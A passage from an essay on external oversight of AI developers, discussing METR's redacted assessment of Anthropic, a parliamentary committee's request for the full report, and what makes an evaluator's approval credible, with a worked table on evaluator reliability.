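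Readers have little means of checking this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It did so in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

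The House of Commons committee on business and science then asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publication, but argued that the committee could still see the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

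Byrne uses the logic of the arrangement against the company. If sensitive details may go to people who check them on the public's behalf, an elected committee seems to have at least as good a claim to see them as a nonprofit the company invited. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that METR's staff can interpret the data while most members of parliament can't. But the company currently chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may repeat, and an audited company isn't supposed to make either decision.

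### Whether someone else's understanding is enough

People routinely rely on what others understand. Few patients read the trials behind their medicines, but they are safer because a regulator does. Similarly, an auditor who examined the bank's model could discover that half of its refusals are mistaken and press the bank to improve it. The applicant would benefit without understanding the model or even knowing about the audit.

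An auditor can't fully replace a loan applicant's own understanding, because he looks at thousands of cases and not at hers. She is the one who would notice if the bank recorded her balance wrongly, and who has to decide whether a shorter loan suits her budget. Vredenburgh's proposal of expert advisers comes closer to meeting this need, because an adviser works for the applicant and looks at her file, whereas an embedded evaluator works for the public at a company's invitation. A statement that the system performs acceptably overall would be little comfort to the woman whose benefits stopped or whose loan the bank refused.

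For some people, the auditor's work is nearly all that matters. Someone who lives near a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has no decision to make about its air filters. Most people are in the same position with the risk that an AI company loses control of a model. They can't inspect the monitoring, and they could use the details only as voters, who need a reliable conclusion more than the evidence.

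### What makes an evaluator worth believing

An expert's reliable conclusion is useful only if outsiders can tell it is reliable. Although they can't judge her evidence, they can ask how often she would have reported a problem if there were one.

Imagine a reader who thinks it 80% likely that a company's monitoring is adequate. An evaluator then approves it. In each case below, the evaluator approves adequate monitoring 95% of the time:

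| How often the evaluator would approve bad monitoring | Reader's confidence after approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 81% |

Readers learn almost nothing from the approval of an evaluator who nearly always approves, even if she is an expert, although her rare criticism would be very informative. They therefore need evidence about whether she is willing and able to object.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges believes an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside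 banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it.

Some details of the November study support these worries. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

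We know all this because METR disclosed it, which counts in its favour. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR has also objected in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This record suggests that METR doesn't belong in the bottom row of the table, but it isn't enough to place METR in the top row. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low, and nobody has yet seen how either side behaves when the evaluator believes the risks are high and the company wants to release the model anyway.

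O'Neill's standard for trustworthy information, that people can trace it to a source and check it, applies to evaluators as well as companies. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's announcement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second evaluator saw the same evidence and independently reached a conclusion, outsiders would have a check on the first without seeing the evidence themselves. OpenAI now has four assessors who could check one another this way, but each works within its own agreed scope, so they may never examine the same thing.
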